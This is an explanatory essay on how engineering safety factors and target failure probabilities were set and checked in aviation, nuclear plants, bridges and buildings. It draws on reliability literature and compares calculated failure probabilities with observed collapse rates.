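In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to sustain about five times his weight and was testing every piece. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) recounts this and the later history of the American rules. During the 1920s, engineers assumed that an aircraft's strength was about twice the largest load it would probably meet, but had few flight measurements. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an Army test and reached 7.8 times the force of gravity in an aircraft designed to fail at 8.5, so the ratio of design strength to load was 1.09. The Army raised the design value for its pursuit aircraft to 12.

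The remedy was to define the largest load an aircraft should meet, called the limit load, and multiply it by a standard factor. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, date the factor of 1.5 to 1930 for tail loads and to 1934 as a formal design requirement of the US Army Air Corps. They found no single origin for the number. Aircraft with an inferred factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely, so the choice resembles calibrating to existing practice without calculating a probability. Zipay and colleagues reject the common story among engineers that 1.5 came from the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength in aluminium, because the factor was in use before the relevant alloy and the ratio for early aircraft materials ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

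US law now requires a safety factor of 1.5 for large airliners unless a rule specifies otherwise. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and must not break below 1.5 times that load. Zipay and colleagues say the extra strength is for loads above the limit, the larger deflections they cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it isn't meant to cover mistakes in analysis, bad design, faulty manufacture or variation in materials.

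Engineers allow for variation in materials separately, by using a statistical minimum strength. If a part's failure would leave no other path for the load, they use a strength that at least 99 percent of specimens should exceed, with 95 percent confidence. Where other parts could take over, they use a value that 90 percent should exceed. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, note that aerospace practice is already close to LRFD because it raises loads and reduces strengths separately. However, it has no target reliability from which to calculate the size of these adjustments.

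Zipay and colleagues model how the safety factor affects risk by assuming that loads are normally distributed around zero and that every airframe has exactly the required strength. If the limit load is n standard deviations above zero and the factor is F, a load breaks the structure with probability Φ(−nF). The table applies this formula.

| Factor | Limit load at 2 standard deviations | Limit load at 3 standard deviations |
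|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 290,000 |

With a factor of 1.5, raising the limit load from two standard deviations to three makes failure about 400 times less likely. Most of the safety therefore comes from how the limit load is defined, and 1.5 doesn't correspond to any particular failure probability. The model is too crude to estimate the actual failure rate of airliners, partly because it leaves out weak airframes.

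Aircraft sometimes meet loads above the design limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in a gust that investigators judged to be considerably above that limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, before its crew recovered control. Zipay and colleagues cite such cases to explain the safety factor's purpose. Lowering the factor would save about 4 percent of structural weight at 1.4 and 10.5 percent at 1.25, but fewer aircraft would survive these events.

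### One in a billion for aircraft systems

In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on the ground, deployed in flight. All 223 people on board died. The structure failed because a system malfunctioned, and making a wing somewhat stronger does little to protect against such malfunctions.

For systems, regulators require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The number began with accident records. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, with about 10 percent due to aircraft systems. A new aircraft should do no worse, so all its systems together get a limit of one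 accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the limit equally gives

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This target also comes from existing practice, but it is based on observed accidents instead of calculated reliability indices. The figure of 100 conditions is an assumed round number. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total failure probability three times the overall target.

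Engineers cannot verify the limit for one failure condition by observing aircraft in service, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take over 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. They instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components, which they can observe. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of failures disable both computers, perhaps through a shared software fault, a double failure happens about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the limit allows.

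Regulators don't rely on the calculation alone. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says designers should assume that any single element can fail during a flight, however improbable the failure. The aircraft should still be able to fly and land safely. Designers should also consider combinations of failures, unless the combination is extremely improbable. A manufacturer therefore can't justify relying on a single critical valve by calculating that it fails once in 10 billion hours.

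The 1.5 load factor and the one-in-a-billion failure target coexist because they deal with different kinds of failure. A wing has a load and a strength, so an engineer can multiply the load by 1.5 and test whether the wing holds. A computer that gives a wrong command has no comparable load and strength. A numerical target suits the computer because engineers can count failures of similar units and add backups. For a wing, the same target would depend on the probability of gusts far beyond those in most flight records. Airframes also use redundancy. In a fail-safe structure, the remaining parts can carry the limit load after any one member breaks.

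### Dividing a nuclear plant's risk among its parts

Designers of nuclear plants couldn't rely on experience in the same way. Chou, Mensing and colleagues (1980), in *Seismic Safety Margins Research Program Load Combination Project*, argued against calibrating to existing practice because there were few plants and none had a long record. Those plants had also experienced hardly any of the extreme loads they were designed to survive, so an absence of failures proved little. The existing rules might even have been too conservative.

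Their proposal for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started from the whole plant:

1. Set a low limit on the risk from the plant.
2. Divide that risk among the plant's safety systems.
3. Divide each system's share among its components.
4. Choose load and resistance factors that bring each component close to its target.

Safety analysts normally calculate plant risk from component failure probabilities. Working backward from a plant limit has many solutions, because different combinations of targets for hundreds of components can meet the same limit. Suppose a system has 20 components, fails if any of them fails, and has a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Dividing that equally gives each component a target of 1 in 20,000. If the plant has two independent copies of the system and needs only one, each copy can have a failure probability of about 1 in 32, and each component about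 1 in 630. But this looser target may be unsafe for earthquakes, the most important load, because they shake both copies at once.

Chou and colleagues doubted that the failure probability should be divided equally among components, because some cost much more to strengthen than others. Under the exponential cost formula from the previous section, the total cost for components in series is lowest when each one's failure probability is proportional to its cost of strengthening, so a component that costs nine times as much to strengthen gets nine times the failure probability.

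Engineers also began to calculate which loads to combine. Suppose a site has one six-hour windstorm a year and an earthquake once in 1,000 years, and the two are independent. An earthquake will begin during a windstorm about once in 1.5 million years. But if an earthquake has a 1 percent chance of breaking a pipe, the two will occur together once in 100,000 years, so that combination deserves much more attention. In a sample table of factors, Chou and colleagues gave earthquake load a factor of 0 for a target failure probability of 1 in 100, 0.5 for 1 in 1,000 and 1.4 for 1 in 10,000.

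They proposed searching for the best factors much as the National Bureau of Standards did, but with failure probabilities in place of strengths. One measure they suggested was the squared difference between a component's failure probability and its target. If the target is 1 in 100,000, a component that is ten times too likely to fail counts 100 times as much as one that is ten times safer than necessary.

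ASME later adopted a form of this allocation for operating plants. Since 2019, Section XI, Division 2 of its code has set out programmes in which owners derive component reliability targets from plant-level goals and choose inspection and monitoring to meet them.

### When a fixed factor is enough

The 1.5 factor has lasted largely because of testing. A test to the full design load can expose a mistake in the analysis that no probability model included. Some NASA projects skipped such tests and used a higher factor instead, such as 2.0 for metal parts of the Hubble Space Telescope and 3.0 for Skylab's launch shroud. Zipay and colleagues object to the resulting habit of treating 2.0 as general permission not to test. Doubling the calculated strength doesn't help if the load takes a path that the analyst missed.

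Fleet size and inspection also affect the choice of safety factor. A commercial aircraft typically has a design life of 75,000 flights over 30 years, and manufacturers may build thousands of copies, so Larsen and Raju consider its maximum loads very well defined. Airlines can also find and repair cracks between flights. Most spacecraft fly once, in poorly measured conditions, and nobody can inspect them after launch. Yet NASA's usual factor for metal structures is 1.4, lower than the factor for airliners, because saving weight is so important. The 1.4 factor came from a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, where engineers paired it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with no extra margin against yielding, and used other safeguards such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit loads.

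The design of the Space Shuttle's lightweight fuel tank came closer to LRFD. Its engineers applied a factor of 1.25 to steady, predictable loads such as thrust and 1.4 to the rest, provided that the steady loads made up at least 75 percent of the total. This gave a combined factor between 1.25 and 1.29 and helped cut the tank's weight by 6,000 pounds. The engineers separated loads by uncertainty, as the building codes do, but without a target probability of failure. According to Larsen and Raju, NASA has never set one for structures.

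Muller and Schmid predicted in 1978 that reliability methods would have limited use in airframe design, because the traditional safety factor covered so many contingencies. Nearly four decades later, Larsen and Raju found much of the practice from that period unchanged. They want aerospace engineers to adopt LRFD, but calibrating it for steel buildings took seven years of research, and the aerospace industry has little reason to change quickly because its structures rarely fail in flight.

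Designers of aircraft systems could use an explicit target failure probability because components fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and designers can install duplicates. Nuclear engineers needed a target more because they had neither a large fleet of reactors nor experience of the extreme loads, but this also made the result hard to check. Chou and colleagues thought conclusive tests of their method would be very expensive and slow, so in the meantime they proposed relying on peer review, comparison with designs under the current codes, and calibration to existing standards where possible.

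## What a calculated failure probability means

The Eurocode's 50-year target for ordinary buildings corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 14,000. This is a notional failure probability, which engineers compute with agreed models and data to compare designs. It is not a forecast that one such building in 14,000 will fail within 50 years.

A notional probability differs from an observed frequency, which is the number of failures divided by the number of structures observed. It also need not be anyone's degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects a failure given the information they have. All three follow the same rules of arithmetic, so a reader cannot tell which one a figure like 1 in 14,000 is from the number alone.

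Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that engineers still disagree about what calculated failure probabilities mean after more than 50 years of using them. The paper also discusses whether a structure has a "true" probability of failure that a calculation could get right or wrong.

### Whether a beam has a true failure probability

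Part of the disagreement is about the word "true". Teichgräber, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in *On the edge of structural code development* (2024) and calls a value true only if somebody has observed it. On this view, a beam's true probability of failure is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody knows which in advance. Most writers use "true" for the probability engineers would calculate if they knew every distribution perfectly and chance variation were the only uncertainty left. Teichgräber calls this the purely aleatoric probability. Engineers compute a nominal probability, which also includes their lack of knowledge.

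Suppose the 6-metre beam from earlier sections comes from one of two steel mills, and the engineer doesn't know which. Beams from the better mill have an average strength of 84 kilonewton-metres and beams from the other average 76, with a standard deviation of 7 at each mill. Together, the two mills' beams have a mean strength of 80 and a standard deviation of about 8, as before. The load effect still averages 45, with a standard deviation of 6.

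| What the engineer knows | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The beam is from the better mill | 1 in 86,000 |
| The beam is from the other mill | 1 in 2,600 |
| The beam is equally likely to be from either | 1 in 5,000 |

The nominal probability of 1 in 5,000 is the average of the other two. If an engineer made this choice many times, and each mill supplied half the beams, about 1 in 5,000 beams would fail, though neither mill's beams would fail at that rate.

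The probability changes as soon as the engineer reads the mill's stamp, although the beam stays the same. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, therefore treat calculated reliability as a measure of how good the engineer's knowledge is, as well as a physical property of the structure. They add that an unfavorable test result can increase it. Suppose a test lowers the beam's expected strength from 80 to about 74 but cuts the standard deviation from 8 to 2. The reliability index (β) rises from 3.5 to 29/√(2² + 6²) = 4.6, because the engineer can now rule out a much weaker beam.

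### What a code writer can claim

*Annex D* of the JCSS model code compares three ways to interpret these probabilities. Under a frequency interpretation, N similar structures that each fail with annual probability p should produce about pTN failures in T years. A committee with an annual target of 1 in 100,000 would be predicting about 50 failures among 100,000 buildings over 50 years. JCSS rules out this interpretation for structural design because the data are too scarce and generic, and conditions don't stay constant. A code writer can still make the conditional claim that a structure has a certain failure probability if the models are right.

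Under a purely formal interpretation, the probabilities have no meaning outside the procedure. The committee adjusts the procedure until the resulting designs match those of the previous code on average. Another code with larger standard deviations and a correspondingly higher target probability would be just as good.

This interpretation is easy to defend, but it rules out some useful applications. Cost optimisation multiplies the probability of failure by a sum of money, which makes no sense if the probability is only an internal setting. Engineers also couldn't use test results to update their beliefs about a particular structure.

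JCSS recommends a Bayesian interpretation, in which probabilities are degrees of belief. A group of experts supplies the initial distributions, and engineers update them when they have data. With enough data, the result approaches an observed frequency. JCSS claims that the probabilities will be correct on average over many decisions, provided the experts' judgments are not systematically too optimistic or pessimistic.

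JCSS suggests that calibration to common practice can meet this condition, but calibration can also hide a bias. If the experts overestimate every standard deviation, the error mostly cancels out of the new designs, but the calculated failure probabilities are still too high. Detecting this bias would require counting real failures, and the count would also include failures caused by gross errors, which the calculation leaves out.

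Vrouwenvelder and colleagues describe probabilistic methods more modestly, as book-keeping that keeps probabilities consistent with models and observations. This is useful even if the models are wrong, but it doesn't correct them.

### Similar data, different tails

Small failure probabilities depend on the tail of a distribution, the part far from the mean, where engineers have few data.

Suppose the largest load in a year has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. An engineer might describe it with a normal distribution, a lognormal one, or a Gumbel distribution, which is common for the largest value in a period. The chance that the load exceeds 2, which is four standard deviations above the mean, is as follows:

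- **Normal:** 1 − Φ(4) = 0.00003.
- **Lognormal:** the logarithm of the load has a standard deviation of √ln(1 + 0.25²) = 0.246 and a mean of −0.030, so the chance is 1 − Φ((ln 2 + 0.030)/0.246) = 0.0017.
- **Gumbel:** the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − u)/s)). Here s = 0.25√6/π = 0.195 and u = 1 − 0.577s = 0.887, so the chance is 0.0033.

The next table gives the chance of exceeding several loads in one year.

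| Load, as a multiple of the mean | Normal | Lognormal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 1.75 | 0.13% | 0.83% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.17% | 0.33% |

In 50 years of records, an engineer would expect about one year with a load above 1.5 if loads follow the normal distribution and about two if they follow either of the others. Random variation easily hides a difference that small. Loads above 2 would make the distributions easier to tell apart, but 85 percent of 50-year records would contain none even if loads followed the Gumbel distribution.

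A structure with a strength of exactly 2 therefore has an annual failure probability of 1 in 32,000 or 1 in 300, depending on which distribution is chosen, and the data give little basis for choosing. To keep the probability at 1 in 10,000, the structure needs a strength of 1.93 under the normal distribution, 2.42 under the lognormal and 2.68 under the Gumbel.

Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, warned that this arbitrariness limits the use of reliability theory, especially when designers need high reliability and have little information. They blamed attempts to choose a distribution solely from physical and statistical evidence. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* reports that the reliability of designs under the current Eurocode also depends strongly on the statistical assumptions.

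JCSS agrees that determining the type of distribution would take unrealistic amounts of data, so it prescribes standard types. JCSS's *Reliability* allows other types in special situations, but only after engineers test them against representative observations. The same chapter allows approximate calculation methods to overestimate β by at most 5 percent of the target. At a target of 4.2, a 5 percent error changes the failure probability by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the choice between a normal and a Gumbel load changed it by a factor of 100 in the example. Using standard distributions makes different engineers' results comparable, but the tails of those distributions may still be wrong.

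### Getting the tail from physics

For brittle materials, some researchers want to derive the tail from how cracks grow. In the introduction to their book, Bazant and Le (2017) call probabilistic safety analysis without realistic failure mechanics "a fiction". Checking a failure probability of 1 in a million from test results alone would take about 100 million specimens, so they want a theory that other kinds of experiment can support.

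The distribution of a part's strength depends on how its material shares load. In a ductile part, load can move from weak spots to stronger ones, so the part's strength reflects many elements together and its distribution is close to normal. A perfectly brittle part, like a chain, breaks as soon as its weakest element does. Standard theory gives its strength a Weibull distribution, which has a longer lower tail. Quasibrittle materials, such as concrete, fibre composites and many ceramics, lie between these extremes.

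Bažant, Le and Bazant (2009), in *Scaling of strength and lifetime probability distributions of quasibrittle structures*, start from tiny cracks that jump from atom to atom. They conclude that the strength of a small element roughly follows a normal distribution down to a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a Weibull tail below that. A laboratory that breaks 100 small specimens would probably see only the normal part.

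A large structure exposes the tail because it contains many elements. If P₁ is the probability that one element fails at a given stress, and a structure of N independent elements fails when any one of them does, its failure probability is

P_N = 1 − (1 − P₁)^N

Half of structures with 5,000 elements fail by the stress at which only 1 in 7,200 single elements would. At about this size, almost the whole strength distribution becomes Weibull. Bažant and colleagues argue that safety factors based on experience are not enough for quasibrittle structures, because the type of distribution changes with size. The formula also suggests that engineers can learn about the lower tail of the distribution for small specimens by breaking large ones.

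The choice of distribution matters a great deal at low failure probabilities. Suppose two materials have the same mean strength and a coefficient of variation of 5 percent, but strength is normally distributed in one and follows a Weibull distribution in the other. One in a million specimens is weaker than 76 percent of the mean in the normal material and 59 percent in the Weibull material. The gap below the mean grows from 24 to 41 percent of the mean, and *A probabilistic peridynamic framework* (2022) also states that it almost doubles. At a stress of 76 percent of the mean strength, about 1 in 1,500 specimens of the Weibull material would break, compared with one in a million of the normal material.

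The theory fits strength tests on ceramics and lifetime tests on Kevlar composites that a plain Weibull distribution does not explain. However, Bažant and colleagues describe their step from the growth of tiny cracks to the growth of large ones as a plausible explanation, not a proof. Other researchers doubt that the Weibull form is right even for brittle materials. *Fracture strength* (2014) reports that the link between defect size and material strength is far from simple, and that another method fitted the strength data significantly better.

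*Fracture strength of disordered media* (2011) criticises the standard practice of fitting a Weibull or Gumbel curve to test results and extending it into the tail, because a good fit doesn't limit the relative error there. For example, a curve could be within 0.1 percentage points of the truth everywhere and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 where the true probability is 1 in a million.

Physics can narrow the choice of strength distribution, but researchers have not agreed on which one to use. And fracture mechanics can't help engineers choose a distribution for loads such as the weight of a crowd in an office.

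### Why comparisons can still be sound

The usual defence of calculated failure probabilities is that code committees need them only to compare designs. The National Bureau of Standards called β a measure of "relative reliability" and calculated it for every design with the same method and statistics. Ditlevsen and Madsen compare this with materials testing, where results from two laboratories are comparable only if both use the same test.

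The three load distributions show how well this can work. Suppose an accepted design has a strength of 2 and carries the load from the earlier example. The committee wants a second design to be equally reliable under a load with the same mean but a coefficient of variation of 0.37, the bureau's value for wind. The committee uses the same type of distribution for both loads.

| Assumed distribution | Annual failure probability of the accepted design | Strength needed by the second design |
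|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 32,000 | 2.48 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 600 | 2.69 |
| Gumbel | 1 in 300 | 2.48 |

The failure probabilities differ by a factor of about 100, but the required strengths differ by only 8 percent. If the second load also had a coefficient of variation of 0.25, the required strength would be exactly 2 in every case. As described earlier, Köhler applies the same reasoning to errors in the standard deviation when he argues for copying existing practice.

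The errors cancel only if they affect both designs similarly. Suppose the familiar load is normally distributed, but a new type of load with the same mean and standard deviation follows a Gumbel distribution. A committee that treats both as normal will require a strength of 2 for each and report equal reliability, although the structure under the new load is about 100 times as likely to fail.

New materials create the same problem, because long experience with steel doesn't show whether the distribution assumed for a new material is wrong. If a committee assumes that the strength of the Weibull material above is normally distributed, it will accept a stress that breaks 1 in 1,500 specimens, believing that it breaks 1 in a million.

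Errors in a calculated failure probability also do not cancel when a committee compares it with an observed frequency, such as the annual risk of death in a car. If a building's calculated collapse probability is ten times too low, the comparison with driving is wrong by the same factor.

Cost optimisation has this weakness too, because it weighs the calculated probability against real money. Ditlevsen and Madsen conclude that if a committee chooses the cost of failure independently of the probability model, it must accept that the size of the structure will depend on the model.

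In the earlier paper *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, Ditlevsen considered calibration to existing practice the only practicable and politically reasonable way to set a target. He also found several ambiguities in using a partial-factor code to set the target for a fully probabilistic one. Under a fully probabilistic code, engineers would use the calculated probability itself to decide whether a design is acceptable, so a ranking of designs would not be enough.

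### One member and the whole structure

Even if the β calculated for a beam were correct, it would apply only to that beam, not to the building. Teichgräber notes that codes based on partial factors typically check each member separately and don't analyse the whole system.

Suppose four of the 6-metre beams, each with a β of 3.5, stand side by side. Their strengths vary independently, but the same load acts on all of them.

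| When the structure collapses | β | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| When any one beam fails | 3.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| When the total load exceeds the combined strength | 4.9 | 1 in 1.7 million |

If the failure of any one of the four beams causes collapse, the structure's failure probability is almost four times that of one beam. If the beams can share the load, a strong beam makes up for a weak one. Their combined strength averages 320 kilonewton-metres with a standard deviation of 8√4 = 16, while the total load effect averages 180 with a standard deviation of 24. This gives β = 140/√(16² + 24²) = 4.9.

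Load sharing works only if a beam keeps carrying its load after it yields. If the beams are brittle, the first one to break drops its share, and each of the others suddenly has to carry a third more.

Real structures contain both arrangements, and their members' failures are partly correlated. Meinen and Steenbergen (2025) describe a common approximation that estimates a system's reliability from each member's β and sensitivity factors. The beams here share a load and have a sensitivity factor of 0.6 for it, so the safety margins of any two beams have a correlation of 0.6² = 0.36. At that correlation, two beams would rarely fail together, so the first collapse probability in the table is nearly four times that of a single beam.

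The JCSS targets apply to the whole structure, or approximately to the member or failure mode that dominates its risk, whereas the bureau's targets apply to members. JCSS therefore asks for higher reliability when a structure has several equally important ways to fail. It also asks engineers to assess how likely the structure is to collapse after one member fails.

A reliability calculation for a whole system can still leave out the most common causes of collapse. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues, who calculate the reliability of systems with several members, note that real structures don't typically fail because a conventional load peaks.

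### The condition behind the targets

The JCSS targets assume quality assurance measures, such as supervision of design and construction, that are supposed to prevent gross errors. The targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures caused by human error or ignorance. A β of 4.2 therefore corresponds to an annual failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 only if the designers and builders made no such error.

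*Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* proposes describing a structure's safety with two numbers: the theoretical failure probability and a measure of how prone the structure is to failure from gross errors. It argues against merging these two kinds of risk into one probability and proposes treating the two numbers as independent variables when optimising a design.

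## How the calibrations compare with later data and real failures

Engineers can check a calibrated code by recomputing the reliability index (β) of its designs with newer data on loads and strengths, to see whether they still meet the code's target. They can also count collapses, to see whether structures fail about as often as the calculations imply. A code can pass the first check and fail the second because reliability calculations leave out gross errors, which cause some of the collapses.

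### New data on traffic, wind and snow

Researchers calibrated the American bridge code to 75 years of traffic, which they extrapolated from only 9,250 trucks in Ontario. Nowak and Iatsko replaced that survey with weight records for 34 million vehicles at 37 sites in 18 states. They calculated the bending and shear that each vehicle would cause on spans of 30 to 200 feet and extrapolated from these results to estimate the heaviest load in 75 years. They then computed β for steel, prestressed concrete and reinforced concrete girders designed to the 2014 code.

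β came out at about 3.5, the original target, with little variation between designs. That is a good result for a calibration based on such a small survey. The weak point was short spans, where the code's nominal traffic load is too low.

Nowak and Iatsko still recommend different factors. The original researchers set each factored load about two standard deviations above the mean load. The design point lies closer to the mean, and factors taken from it are about 10 percent lower for both load and resistance. The required strength depends on the load factors divided by the resistance factor, so the lower load factors don't mean that bridges are stronger than they need to be. The table shows the net effect for a steel girder with nominal dead and live loads of 1 each.

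| | Dead load factor | Live load factor | Resistance factor | Required strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 code | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Proposed | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 3.11 |

The proposed factors require 3.7 percent more strength here, and between 3 and 5 percent more across the designs that Nowak and Iatsko examined.

They kept the original statistics for strength, although newer tests show that materials have become more predictable. Reinforcing steel, for example, now averages 13 percent above its specified yield strength, with a coefficient of variation of only 3 percent. They estimate that girders are on average 5 to 10 percent stronger than the original calibration assumed. For a steel girder with equal average dead and live loads, that extra strength would raise β by about 0.4 to 0.7 under the lognormal formula, so the true β may be somewhat above 3.5.

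European steel members miss their target by more. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, calculated β for members that carry permanent load plus snow, wind or the weight of people and furniture, at nine ratios of variable to total load. The Eurocode's simplest rule for combining loads gave an average 50-year β of 3.6, and the rule that reduces permanent load by 15 percent gave 3.3, against a target of 3.8. The notional failure probabilities are therefore 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 2,100 instead of 1 in 14,000. (The study of the draft second-generation Eurocode described earlier found 3.74 for the simplest rule, using different statistics.)

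Nadolski and colleagues also tested the older factors used in Belarus, which gave an average β of only about 2.3. In their conclusions, they present this figure as the result for "current standards" in general, but it comes from the Belarusian factors.

Taken literally, a β of 2.3 means that about 1 member in 93 fails within 50 years. Nadolski and colleagues point out that nobody has seen failures on that scale and that the construction industry isn't asking for more reliability. They suspect the load statistics are too pessimistic. The Eurocode's total wind force is often more than 40 percent higher than the force measured in wind-tunnel tests. Most surveys of the weight of people and furniture are over 30 years old, and the standard model built on them seems to predict heavier loads than other models do.

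The amount of steel needed depends heavily on whether that suspicion is right. Nadolski and colleagues calculated one set of factors for a β of 2.3 and another for 3.8. For a roof where snow makes up 70 percent of the nominal load, the second set requires 59 percent more strength. Their data can't show whether the suspicion is right, because β moved within a band 1.1 wide on average when they varied the uncertain inputs within plausible limits. A band of that width centred on 2.3 corresponds to failure probabilities from 1 in 25 to 1 in 460.

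One worry about the original American calibration was that it penalised excess strength and missing strength equally. Penalising weak designs more heavily changed the required strengths by less than 5 percent, as long as snow, wind and the weight of people and furniture each had their own factor. Giving each load its own factor mattered much more, reducing the scatter in β to about a quarter of that under the Eurocode's simplest rule.

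Snow is also the main difficulty for American timber. The engineers who calibrated the timber code around 1990 aimed for a β of 2.3 to 2.5 in bending. Rosowsky, Gromala and Line (2006), in *Keeping Pace with Evolving Load Standards*, repeated the calculation with updated statistics and found values from 1.9 to 3.5, or failure probabilities from 1 in 35 to 1 in 4,300. Members under dead and live load had values of 2.8 to 3.1, above the target. Most of the spread came from snow and wind, which vary from site to site.

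In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards combined eight northern sites into one set of snow statistics. Later analyses treated regions separately and had more years of data. The last column of the table gives the chance that the heaviest snow load in 50 years exceeds 1.6 times its nominal value, the load designers are required to allow for under the 1980 factors. The calculation uses the type of distribution that Rosowsky and colleagues list for each row.

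| Snow statistics | Mean / nominal | Coefficient of variation | Chance of exceeding 1.6 × nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, eight sites combined | 0.82 | 0.26 | 1.0% |
| Northern tier | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.4% |
| Mountain West and Northwest | 0.80 | 0.58 | 6.0% |
| Midwest and Mid-Atlantic | 0.84 | 0.60 | 7.5% |

By this measure, a single national snow factor therefore protects roofs in the northern tier about five times as well as roofs in the Midwest. Rosowsky and colleagues called for better load statistics and suggested that future codes could use local statistics. They did not conclude that timber buildings are unsafe.

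### Counting collapses

A recomputed β still doesn't measure how often structures actually fail. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) compares the median published failure probability with the median observed collapse frequency for several types of structure. All values are annual, and those for nuclear plants refer to reactor core damage rather than collapse.

| Structure | Calculated failure probability | Observed frequency | Ratio |
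|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 3.2 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.5 |
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 | 1.7 |
| Retaining walls | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,200 | 1.7 |
| Wind turbines | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.3 |
| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.15 |
| Nuclear power plants | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.9 |

(Proske also lists a ratio of 2.5 for stadiums, but the two probabilities given for them have a ratio of 8.5.)

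Except for nuclear plants, the calculated failure probabilities are higher than the observed failure frequencies, typically by a factor of about 2, so structures seem to be a little safer than engineers calculate.

The results behind the medians vary enormously, however. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, drew on 21 studies that calculated failure probabilities for wind, snow, fire, foundations, earthquakes and human error, among other causes. The results ranged from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion per year. Proske and Schmid acknowledge that these studies aren't representative of the building stock. A different selection of studies could easily change the median by more than a factor of 3.

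The observed frequency of 1 in 300,000 is worldwide and excludes earthquakes and floods. It implies about 4,300 collapses a year among the 1.3 billion buildings that Proske and Schmid assume. Earthquakes alone destroyed between 30,000 and 115,000 houses a year from 2015 to 2020. When earthquakes and floods are included, the calculated median is 6 in 10,000 and the observed frequency is between 1 in 100,000 and 7 in 10,000. The ratio of calculated to observed frequency could therefore be anything from just below 1 to 60.

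Observed collapse frequencies also differ considerably between countries and are high in some developing countries. Proske notes that the causes of collapse can differ even between countries that use the same code, because their engineers and builders have different levels of training. Italian road bridges collapse under traffic more often than those elsewhere in Europe. Since the design standards are similar, Proske attributes this to poor maintenance. How often structures collapse therefore depends on more than the code.

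### Comparing collapses with the targets

The calculated values in the table come from published studies of many kinds of structures, including old ones. Comparing the observed frequencies with the targets in the codes is less reassuring.

The American bridge target, a reliability index of 3.5 over 75 years, allows a failure probability of 1 in 4,300, which averages 1 in 320,000 per year. Bridges collapse nearly 40 times as often. Buildings collapse about 2.5 times as often as the Eurocode's annual target of 4.7 implies, but only a quarter as often as implied by the 4.2 that JCSS recommends for ordinary buildings. Whether structures are safer or less safe than calculated therefore depends on which calculation is used.

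The bridge comparison is also uneven because the target applies to a girder under traffic and its own weight, while many publications identify rivers as the main cause of bridge collapse. Floods wash away the soil under foundations, erode the banks and pile debris against piers. At least 62 bridges collapsed in the German floods of July 2021. Strengthening a girder does not protect a pier from losing its foundation, so the number of collapses mostly reflects dangers that the girder's β does not cover.

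### How errors and hidden strength offset each other

Proske's ratios seem to contradict Ellingwood's older view that most structural failures come from errors in planning, design, construction and use, not from random variation in loads and strengths (*Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, 1987). Ellingwood pointed out that load and resistance factor design treats the random variation better than earlier methods did but still ignores the errors. Real failures should therefore be more frequent than calculated ones.

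*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error. It also cites the British Bragg Report, whose investigators found hardly any failures that the technology of the time could not have prevented.

Errors can cause most building collapses even though buildings collapse less often than calculated. If errors cause 60 to 90 percent of collapses, only 10 to 40 percent come from the kind of variation that reliability calculations include. The observed frequency of collapses from that variation would be between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 760,000 per year, so the calculated median of 1 in 94,000 would be between 8 and 32 times too high. Gross errors add failures that the calculations leave out, but something else lowers the real failure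 rate by more than the errors raise it.

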